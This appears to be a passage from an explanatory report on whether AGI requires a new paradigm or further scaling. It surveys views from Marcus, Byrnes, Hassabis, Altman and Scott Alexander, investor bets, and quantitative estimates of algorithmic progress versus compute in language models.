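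Marcus concludes that more examples make such failures rarer without removing their cause. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to co-found Unreasonable Labs, similarly told Transformer that a language model is like a net, which more data and parameters make denser without ever closing all the small holes. He thinks people invent new concepts by continually revising a graph of the ones they have, which a model with fixed weights can't do. He proposes combining a language model with a symbolic procedure, an approach called neurosymbolic AI.

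The argument identifies a real weakness in some networks, but it leaves open how rare the failures must become before they stop mattering. Symbolic AI has also done poorly on its own. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules for diagnosing bacterial infections, but the program lacked any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. A hybrid partly avoids this problem by learning what people can't write down. Some hybrids already exist, such as V4 working with a proof-checking program. If these count as neurosymbolic, engineers have already begun to add the missing symbolic part through the harness, the software around the model. Marcus and Cao would have a stronger case for a new principle if the symbols had to be part of the model's own reasoning.

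Many researchers sympathise with this view. In the survey for AAAI's report, 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Only about 55% of respondents chose to answer those questions, so those who held this view were about a third of all respondents.

### Byrnes: a brain-like method could need very little compute

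The most far-reaching claim comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. He finds that they can't act independently on a large scale. For example, groups of language models can't found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help, as groups of people can.

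His evidence that a better method exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million similar units, all running more or less the same learning algorithm and starting from random settings. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and computers. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language that nobody had taught them, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text wouldn't start to produce it.

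From this Byrnes draws some startling estimates.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess for the new method |
|---|---|
| Hardware for one human-level system, including its training | About one consumer gaming chip |
| Training compute | A thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Training time from random settings to adult level | Perhaps a couple of weeks |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
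| Time for that last step | 0 to 2 years |
| Time until human-level AI arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |

He expects recalcitrance, in Bostrom's formula, to be very low once someone finds the right method, so progress would be fast even without a large increase in effort. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it.

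The cortex is good evidence that a more efficient learner is possible, but we can't infer from it how hard one would be to build. Byrnes admits that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed how the cortex works, but argues that some simple ideas take a long time to find, such as wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for causal inference. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that even if intelligence has a simple core, the algorithms that follow from it could take a long time to develop. The transformer's history gives this objection some support, since engineers have spent years improving a design whose main idea was there at the start. Byrnes thinks such improvements mostly reflect language models' dependence on data and compute, and that a brain-like system wouldn't share this dependence.

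The size of Byrnes's estimate is also a reason for caution. He expects a new method to do much more than 2022's language models with a thousandth of their compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the required compute by a factor of 29 at most.

*Foom & Doom 1* states that language models will never scale to superintelligence but doesn't defend the claim. Byrnes gives part of the missing argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose a program learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps, changing its weights throughout. Developers train a transformer to predict the program's moves, then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all the program's later weight changes using only temporary activations. Byrnes accepts that a transformer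 can imitate a few steps of learning this way but thinks it can't imitate millions. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate what a person knows today but not the years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

Byrnes also imagines a model whose training data contains nothing related to linear algebra, but whose prompt contains textbooks on the subject. He predicts that the model would be unable to build on the ideas, because each concept depends on others that it has never learned. One commenter objected that the model could write explanations for itself as it went along, and that RL could train it to write useful ones. Byrnes answered that the notes would just be more textbook material, which the same fixed network would have to understand from scratch for every new token. Another commenter suspected that the same argument would once have seemed to rule out models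 doing eight hours of expert work. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do the eight-hour tasks used by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, without learning anything new.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes also says his post should not be read as proof that language models can't reach superintelligence. Developers could repeatedly train a model on its new experience by gradient descent, and Byrnes leaves open whether this would work. If it did, continual learning would come from a known principle and a good deal of engineering.

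### What Byrnes infers for safety and regulation

If Byrnes is right about compute, rules based on compute would miss the most dangerous systems. A system that needed so little compute would fall far below the European Union's threshold. He expects tens of thousands of people or groups would be able to train one. Knowing where every large data centre is would then be only slightly useful. He also thinks campaigns against large language models could backfire, because researchers looking for a replacement can present their work as the safer choice. He hopes those researchers keep failing until there is a much better plan for making brain-like AI safe.

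Byrnes concludes that safety researchers need to prepare while the new method still looks unimportant, because there may not be a long period of use in which to find its faults. Tests before release would also be less informative, because a system that keeps learning could later become able to do things it couldn't do when tested. Weaker AI systems might not help much with alignment research. He expects that any brain-like system good enough to contribute would find it easier to invent superintelligence.

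These conclusions depend on his estimates of compute and research time, which have little evidence behind them. But a less extreme version of the argument doesn't require the estimates to be so low. Marblestone told Transformer that language models seem to absorb roughly normal human values from their training text, which gives developers something to adjust. A system that learned entirely from its own rewards would lack that starting point, so a move to Silver's approach could make alignment harder even if it still required a large data centre.

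### The bets so far

Investors are funding several of these ideas at once. The figures come from Transformer.

| Company | Money raised | Approach | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Over $1 billion | World models that predict the results of actions | No plans for revenue yet |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Over $1 billion | RL without human data | No product yet |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | $1 billion | World models | An interactive video generator |
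| Odyssey | $310 million | World models | Models its chief executive compares to GPT-2 |
| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | $13.5 million | Neurosymbolic AI | An early test in materials design |

Neither AMI Labs nor Ineffable Intelligence has a proven rival to language models. World models are already useful for making images and training self-driving cars, but they often represent the world only superficially. In Google's Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes from a text prompt, an AI agent can do little besides walk and jump for a few minutes. World Labs says of both Genie 3 and its own system that a generated city may look perfect from above but break down when someone tries to drive through it.

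Odyssey's comparison with GPT-2 implies that these models will also need a lot more data. The most useful data would be first-person video of ordinary tasks, and some start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras. So a new principle would still need a lot of engineering, and possibly its own period of scaling.

The one test from Unreasonable Labs shows how hard it is to prove that a system has gone beyond its training data. The company says an engineer asked its platform for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, and that the platform proposed a successful design based on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced a similar design that looked passable to non-experts. Scientists had been publishing research on butterfly-wing structures for decades.

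### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

The most frequently cited evidence that experts support the critics is the survey in AAAI's March 2025 report. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) described this as apparent support for LeCun from most academics in the field.

AAAI invited its whole community to take part, and 475 people responded. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America. Because the respondents volunteered, they may not represent AI researchers in general. They could also skip topics. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example, so the 76% may be a share of considerably fewer than 475 people.

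The wording makes the result harder to interpret. "Current AI approaches" could mean just larger language models, or it could also include RL, test-time compute and the other methods researchers were using by then. "Scaling up" could exclude the incremental improvements that normally accompany a larger model. Someone who expected AGI to need ten more years of careful engineering could have answered "unlikely" without believing that any basic principle was missing. Those who did think one was missing might have disagreed about what it was, as LeCun, Silver and Marcus do.

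The survey also came early in the development of reasoning models, which AAAI's report still listed under research challenges. RL with verifiable rewards has since produced much of the progress in reasoning, programming and computer use. Respondents who doubted that language models could reach V4's level in mathematics were wrong. But the question was about AGI, and strong results on problems with checkable answers don't show whether models can keep learning or run a company on their own. The 76% fairly reflects what many academics believed before most of this progress, and we would need a new survey to know how many have changed their minds.

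## The case for scaling and searching for new ideas at the same time

The largest AI companies already scale known methods and search for new ones at the same time. People who defend this approach ask how much to spend on each.

### Hassabis's even odds

In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2026 Y Combinator interview, Hassabis explained why he saw a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs a big idea. He was pretty sure that pre-training, RL and chains of reasoning would all be part of the final design. He also listed unsolved problems, including continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory. He thought existing techniques might solve these with incremental innovation, and that if they couldn't, no more than one or two big ideas were missing.

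Memory illustrates why Hassabis finds it hard to choose. A model can use only what fits in its context window, the text or other data it works with at one time. A million tokens can hold a lot of text, but Hassabis said they hold only about 20 minutes of live video. Even with a far larger window, the model would have to find the item that matters for the decision at hand. Engineers might solve this by making the window more efficient to search. But Hassabis finds storing everything unsatisfying because the brain keeps mainly what is important, and copying that selectivity might take a new idea.

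Hassabis's estimate is a judgement, and it has changed. In December 2025 he said on Google DeepMind's podcast that he was betting AGI would need both scaling and innovation. A month later, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* that Hassabis, if pushed, would side with those who expect one or two more big innovations. He defines AGI as having every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity. Someone with a less demanding definition could reasonably give existing techniques better odds. Hassabis is sure that large general-purpose models will be a key component of AGI, and wonders only whether they will be the whole of it.

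On the podcast he said DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation. He didn't say whether he meant money, staff or chips. He told Kantrowitz that scaling itself involves innovation, so the two halves overlap. He also has a stake in whether new ideas are needed. He said that if progress needs more scientific innovation, he would back DeepMind to supply it.

### What it costs to divide the effort

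The right split depends on what a laboratory would give up by scaling more slowly and what it would gain by searching harder, so even odds don't imply an even split. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of what it would give up. If a laboratory moves half the compute from its largest training run to experiments on new ideas, the run's reducible loss rises by a factor of 2^a. That is an increase of 3.5% if the exponent a is 0.05, 6.7% if it is 0.093 and 11% if it is 0.154.

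The loss from a smaller training run looks larger when we measure it in time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a laboratory that halves the compute for its largest run falls six months behind a rival that doesn't. Six months is also the upper end of DeepSeek's estimate of how far V4-Pro trails the leading models.

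The gain from searching is much harder to estimate, but it also depends on compute. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis called the cloud "our workbench" and said that researchers have to test a new algorithm at a reasonable scale. Small tests would understate any improvement that grows with scale. A company that has bought chips for scaling is therefore better equipped to search, although a chip can't be used for both at once. Commercial pressure may also push companies towards scaling. Hassabis said on the podcast that the race between companies makes rigorous science harder, even though it has brought far more resources into the field.

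### Altman's bet on another architecture

In February 2026, Sam Altman told students at TreeHacks, a Stanford hackathon, that he would bet there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" (quoted in Dubach, *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*).

Marcus goes too far in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* when he reads this as an admission that AGI requires a new architecture, and as a retreat from Altman's claim a year earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The words Marcus quotes are about where a researcher might look for a "mega breakthrough", and they don't mention AGI. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), Altman also said in this talk that students then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI. He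 can believe that a better architecture exists without believing that AGI depends on it.

Such an architecture would be valuable either way. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains of 7.9 to 29 times in small models. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a gain in that range would equal one and a half to two and a half years of growth in compute.

OpenAI has since hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to lead research on AI architecture. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had made a $2.7 billion deal to bring him and his team back from his start-up, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. The hire is better evidence of OpenAI's interest in new ideas than a remark to students, but it doesn't show how much compute his team will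 get or whether there are better ideas to find.

### Four routes that can run in parallel

*From AGI to ASI* gives the most systematic version of the middle view. It mainly covers what happens after AGI, on the way to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people. But many of the obstacles it discusses could also delay AGI itself.

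Genewein and colleagues describe four routes:

1. Scaling compute, models and data.
2. Shifts to a new algorithmic paradigm, meaning a new basic approach to building AI.
3. Recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems.
4. Groups of AI agents that together can do more than any one of them.

Developers can follow all four routes at once, and progress on one can speed up the others. The first route already includes some of the second. Genewein and colleagues forecast "effective compute" by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Without better algorithms it would be only 3.75, so even a forecast based on scaling depends on researchers continuing to find better methods.

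On the second route, Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from true shifts. They think AGI will require some of the evolutions, which include continual learning, better working memory and training agents in interactive environments. All of these already have large research communities. Shifts are more drastic, such as completely new architectures or a replacement for today's training procedure. By this standard, most of what Hassabis finds missing could come from evolutions. Two readers could therefore agree about the work that remains but give different odds that AI needs a breakthrough, because one calls continual learning a "big idea" and the other calls it an evolution.

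The report pairs each obstacle with forces that might overcome it. The table sorts the ones that bear on the first two routes.

| Route most affected | Obstacle | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Good training data runs out; for text, perhaps later this decade | Synthetic data, simulations, learning from interaction, methods that need less data |
| Scaling | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more infrastructure |
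| New paradigms | Large pre-trained networks, or gradient descent itself, can't reach AGI | Research on evolutions and shifts, possibly with help from AI |
| New paradigms | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Interactive learning and RL; groups of agents might still go further together |
| Both | Each advance takes more research effort than the last | AI systems that make research more efficient |

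Genewein and colleagues list new methods among the remedies for the limits of scaling, because a system that learns from less data would take longer to run out of it. They also list compute among the remedies for a shortage of ideas, because it can run AI systems that do research. This is a good argument against spending everything on one route, but a developer can't use it to decide how to divide a budget. The paper gives no probabilities for these obstacles and treats the importance of each as an open research question.

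Genewein and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to think the current paradigm could go a long way. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but a large network that learns to predict very varied data can approximate its predictions, and planning at test time could approximate its choices. They call this argument neither complete nor conclusive. Simple approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains in intelligence, so a method could be sufficient in theory and still need new ideas to become practical.

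The report suggests that developers may pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling hits a ceiling. That seems likely for a company that still has money and chips, but a stall could also make it harder to fund the search. Investors are paying for data centres because they expect better models to bring in more revenue. If the models stopped improving, research budgets might shrink along with scaling budgets. A laboratory that waited for the ceiling before searching would run that risk, which is a reason to start earlier.

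### How long a missing idea might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that AGI may not be far away even if it needs a new paradigm. He was answering people who say that language models can't become AGI and conclude that AGI's risks are too distant to worry about.

Alexander first asks how much of the present approach would need replacing. He arranges past discoveries as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off from language models. He expects it to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun usually say the field went wrong with the transformer. So the missing idea might be about as big as the 2017 transformer, or at worst as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

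To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. Here, the thing that has lasted is the period since the last big idea. Suppose that idea arrived a years ago and the next one will arrive after a further wait of W years. The whole gap is then a + W, and the share that has already passed is a/(a + W). If we have no reason to think that we are near the start or the end of the gap, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds x years exactly when the share is below a/(a + x), so

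P(W > x) = a/(a + x)

The formula equals one half at x = a, so the median wait is a years. It equals three quarters at x = a/3, so the idea has a 25% chance of arriving within a/3 years. For an idea as big as the transformer, a is 9, so the median wait is nine years and there is a 25% chance that it takes three years or less.

| Last idea of this size, with Alexander's date | Years ago (a) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
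|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and for deep learning, and the others follow from the same formula. His main point is that a 25% chance within three to five years is too high to ignore. He also notes that people who expect language models to reach AGI by themselves often give similar timelines.

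The last column is less favorable to Alexander's argument, because the formula that gives a 25% chance of a transformer-sized idea within three years also gives a 25% chance that it takes more than 27. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to it. He also answers the objection that the easy discoveries are made first, saying that fields usually gain enough researchers to keep the time between advances about constant.

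His list of discoveries is another weak point, because he chose it with hindsight. It has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and the next item in 2010. Anyone who had applied the rule in 1976, nine years into that gap, would have expected a median wait of nine more years, but the actual wait was 34. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so this doesn't refute it. However, someone else could add backpropagation, the method for calculating gradients in layered networks that became popular in 1986, and get a much shorter gap. Hindsight can also make the present look emptier than it is, because the next big idea may already be in a paper that nobody has scaled up.

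The rule also predicts only when an idea of a certain size will arrive, not whether it will solve a particular problem. Researchers could find an architecture as good as Altman hopes for and still not solve continual learning. Hassabis also allows that two ideas may be missing. If the wait for each had a median of nine years and the two waits were independent, the chance of having both within three years would be only 6%, and the median wait for both would be about 22 years.

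### From an idea to a finished system

A new principle also needs time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. He writes that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

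This depends on whether the new method suits what the laboratories already own. The transformer's parallel training suited their chips well, and a design that had to process its experience one step at a time would use them less efficiently. Genewein and colleagues mention possible shifts to analog computing or to chips modelled on the brain, which would require new hardware. Data can be a bottleneck too, as it is for world models. But if Byrnes is right that a brain-like method could run on a gaming chip, hardware would hardly delay it.

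Alexander claims that progress might continue at the same rate even if language models stop improving. He thinks laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling the old one still produces results. If that stopped working, he thinks they would spend "a few months of confusion" trying the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume from where it had left off. He therefore recommends extrapolating from the current trend whether or not language models are enough.

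Alexander offers no evidence for his estimate of a few months. DeepMind's division of effort suggests that some laboratories would have a head start, but none of the best-known alternatives has yet matched language models at general tasks. Early neural networks are a discouraging precedent. According to Transformer, hand-coded rules had overtaken them by 1971, and the next breakthrough on Alexander's list came almost four decades later. Today's researchers have vastly more money and compute, and perhaps AI systems that can help with the search, so a gap that long seems unlikely. But a delay of several years would still break the trend Alexander wants to extrapolate.

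## How much past progress came from ideas and how much from compute

One way to start guessing how much the next idea will matter is to measure how much earlier ones did. Researchers have tried to do this for language models either by comparing published models from different years or by rebuilding old methods and training them alongside new ones.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared published models. They collected results for about 231 models on three standard bodies of text. For each model they had its error, its number of parameters N, its number of training tokens D and its date. They started from the Chinchilla study's scaling law, which separates the effects of model size and data:

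L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that, because methods improve over time, a model with N parameters and D training tokens published t years after a reference date performs as if it had N·e^(gt) parameters and D·e^(ht) tokens, where g and h are yearly rates of improvement. They fitted g and h to the data and used them to calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given error had fallen.

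Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months in their preprint and a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Averaging over their ten best-fitting formulas gives a halving time of 7.8 months. That makes about 14.4 halvings from 2014 to 2023, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of roughly 22,000 (2^14.4).

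Over the same years, developers increased the compute in their training runs about a million-fold. The two gains multiply, so we can compare them by their logarithms. Better methods contributed 4.3 powers of ten and compute 6, so compute accounts for about 58% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues use seven powers of ten for compute from 2012 to 2023, which raises its share to about 62%. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor lowered the models' error, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to better methods.

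Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain by extending a yearly rate over nearly a decade. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and the researchers point out that nothing in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Their formula also can't separate better network design from cleaner training text, because both let a model reach the same error with fewer resources.

### Taking a modern model apart

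Gundlach and colleagues tested components of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to find out which inventions made up the 22,000. They first published these tests in November 2025 and have since revised them. They measured the gains below by replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and comparing the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

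| Modern component | What it does | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each operation | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | The same step after each operation | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Decides how to update each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the network where each token stands | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
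| SwiGLU | Activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the training steps over time | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

These small gains didn't multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer by reverting every component in the table except the optimizer, AdamW. If the separately measured gains had multiplied, the modern transformer would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, it would have been 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 7.9.

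They explain the shortfall by analogy with a Model T engine, which would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one component at a time can therefore exaggerate what each one contributed.

Some changes were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, the total they could account for at small scale is only about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total about 290 times as large.

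### Gains that grow with compute

Scale-dependent improvements could fill much of this gap. Suppose an old method has a scaling exponent of 0.05, a new one has 0.06, and the two have the same constant k. The formula for compute-equivalent gain then reduces to

f(C) = C^(1 − 0.05/0.06) = C^(1/6)

| Compute for the old method (arbitrary units) | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 64 | 2× |
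| 1 million | 10× |
| 1 trillion | 100× |

A researcher who tested the new method with 64 units of compute would find that it saves half the compute, which is useful but unremarkable. At a trillion units, the same method would save 99%, even though nobody had improved it.

To look for this effect, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes.

| Configuration | Parameters | Scaling exponent |
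|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer, based on good practice from 2017 | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later components helped by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, at 0.067 compared with 0.093 for the transformer. With these values, the formula gives a transformer gain proportional to C^0.28, which nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. This fits the rise from 7.9-fold to 29-fold between the two loss levels compared, since an LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to go from the first to the second.

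The benefit of the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale, but for a different reason. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law was correct and calculated what a developer would lose by dividing compute according to Kaplan's rule. With 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. With the constants they used, the best choice is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By their formula, the benefit of switching is about 1.2× for 10^20 operations, 3.4× for 10^22 and 18× for 10^24. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, suggests that the correction took so long to appear partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large.

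Gundlach and colleagues then extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, and obtained a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Powers of ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
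| Total | About 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 3.12 of the 3.53 powers of ten, or 88%. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. This gap might come from better data, many small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, or errors in the exponents.

### One idea that needed scale

Those who think known principles are enough can point out that developers raised the transformer's advantage from 7.9-fold to several hundred by training bigger models, without any further invention. Those who think a new idea is needed can reply that this increase was possible only because someone had invented the transformer. The four later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues reverted gave a combined gain of just 1.33-fold, much less than the transformer itself.

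There is no single correct way to divide the credit between methods and compute, because the size of the gain depends on both. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, estimates how much methods would have improved if the compute used in training had not grown. It uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, in which methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If every training run had stayed at 10^18 operations, they would have become 155 times as efficient. Measured in powers of ten, that is about half the apparent progress, and nearly all of it would still have come from the transformer.

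The measured rate of progress in methods can also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time. The method seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. A steady trend in "algorithmic progress" may therefore reflect growing use of compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

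Small tests understate the benefits of methods that work better at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a very good one could even look harmful. Forethought is more hopeful about large laboratories. It argues that with enough compute, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so developers who keep scaling should be less likely to miss such methods.

A cap on the size of training runs would also hold back methods that depend on scale, so Forethought thinks a cap would be more effective than earlier estimates of algorithmic progress implied. But holding back new methods while training runs keep growing would probably be harder.

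### How well the reconstruction holds up

The largest weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The training runs used about 10^18 operations at most, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves across at least four powers of ten. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curve fixed to their measurements at 10^16 operations, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes is more stable. It was 91% in an earlier version that extended the curves to 2025 levels of compute, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*.

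The estimate also covers only pre-training changes made up to 2023. Mixture of experts may not give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of about 7× at 10^22 operations and another that found 20× at 10^20, and in both studies the gain grew with compute. Counting mixture of experts as scale-dependent, with the size of its gain unchanged, would raise that group's share from 88% to about 97%.

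*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-independent improvements, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which need a lot of compute to show their value. It puts the transformer in the second group and estimates its gain from translation results in the original 2017 paper. For English to German, the best earlier system, which combined several models, used 7.7 × 10^19 operations. A basic transformer did better with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times fewer. A similar comparison for English to French, with a larger transformer, gives a factor of about 52, so the 2025 paper estimates a gain of 20 to 50 times.

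Sanderson and colleagues also trained small GPT-style models. Compute-independent changes made these models up to 3.5 times as efficient. Compute-dependent changes made the smallest models worse, but larger models matched the baseline. We would expect this trend if the benefits of those changes depend on scale, but the experiments did not show the large gains that the theory predicts. They conclude that restrictions on advanced chips can slow progress without stopping it, because some improvements work on modest hardware.

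Published estimates of the transformer's value differ greatly. Ho and colleagues' statistical method gives 7.2×, with a range of 3.3× to 45.7×, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 77× at 2017 levels of compute and several hundred at 2023 levels. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues' main formula uses a constant yearly rate of improvement, whatever the scale.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a more basic problem with their method. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year, but some have better methods, and this may affect how much data they choose to use. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the improvement from methods to data. If they use less data because they can compete without it, the formula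 overstates the improvement from methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

Whitfill can't tell which situation is closer to reality, but one comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues' rate is too high. Their fit gives the data exponent β a value of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. Applied to the whole estimate, this correction would divide the number of halvings by nine and cut the 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold. That is less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls the correction a first-pass figure and says the two values of β could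 differ for many other reasons.

### Better data or better models?

This report counts work on data as engineering effort, but most estimates of algorithmic progress include it without measuring it separately. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of data from that of other algorithmic improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models from scratch on the different combinations, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

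Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe, GPT-2's, with the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 text consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 collection was much larger, and its makers had trained a program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

Once again, the separate gains didn't multiply. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. Their experiment also starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it can't measure the gain from the transformer itself, the most valuable idea in Gundlach and colleagues' table.

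The result probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful data selection because they can absorb so little. They also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing instability like that DeepSeek ran into with V4. A comparison of efficiency at small scale doesn't capture this benefit.

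### Estimates of the yearly rate

Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of the error in predicting text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks and estimate how much less compute a given level of ability requires each year.

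*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

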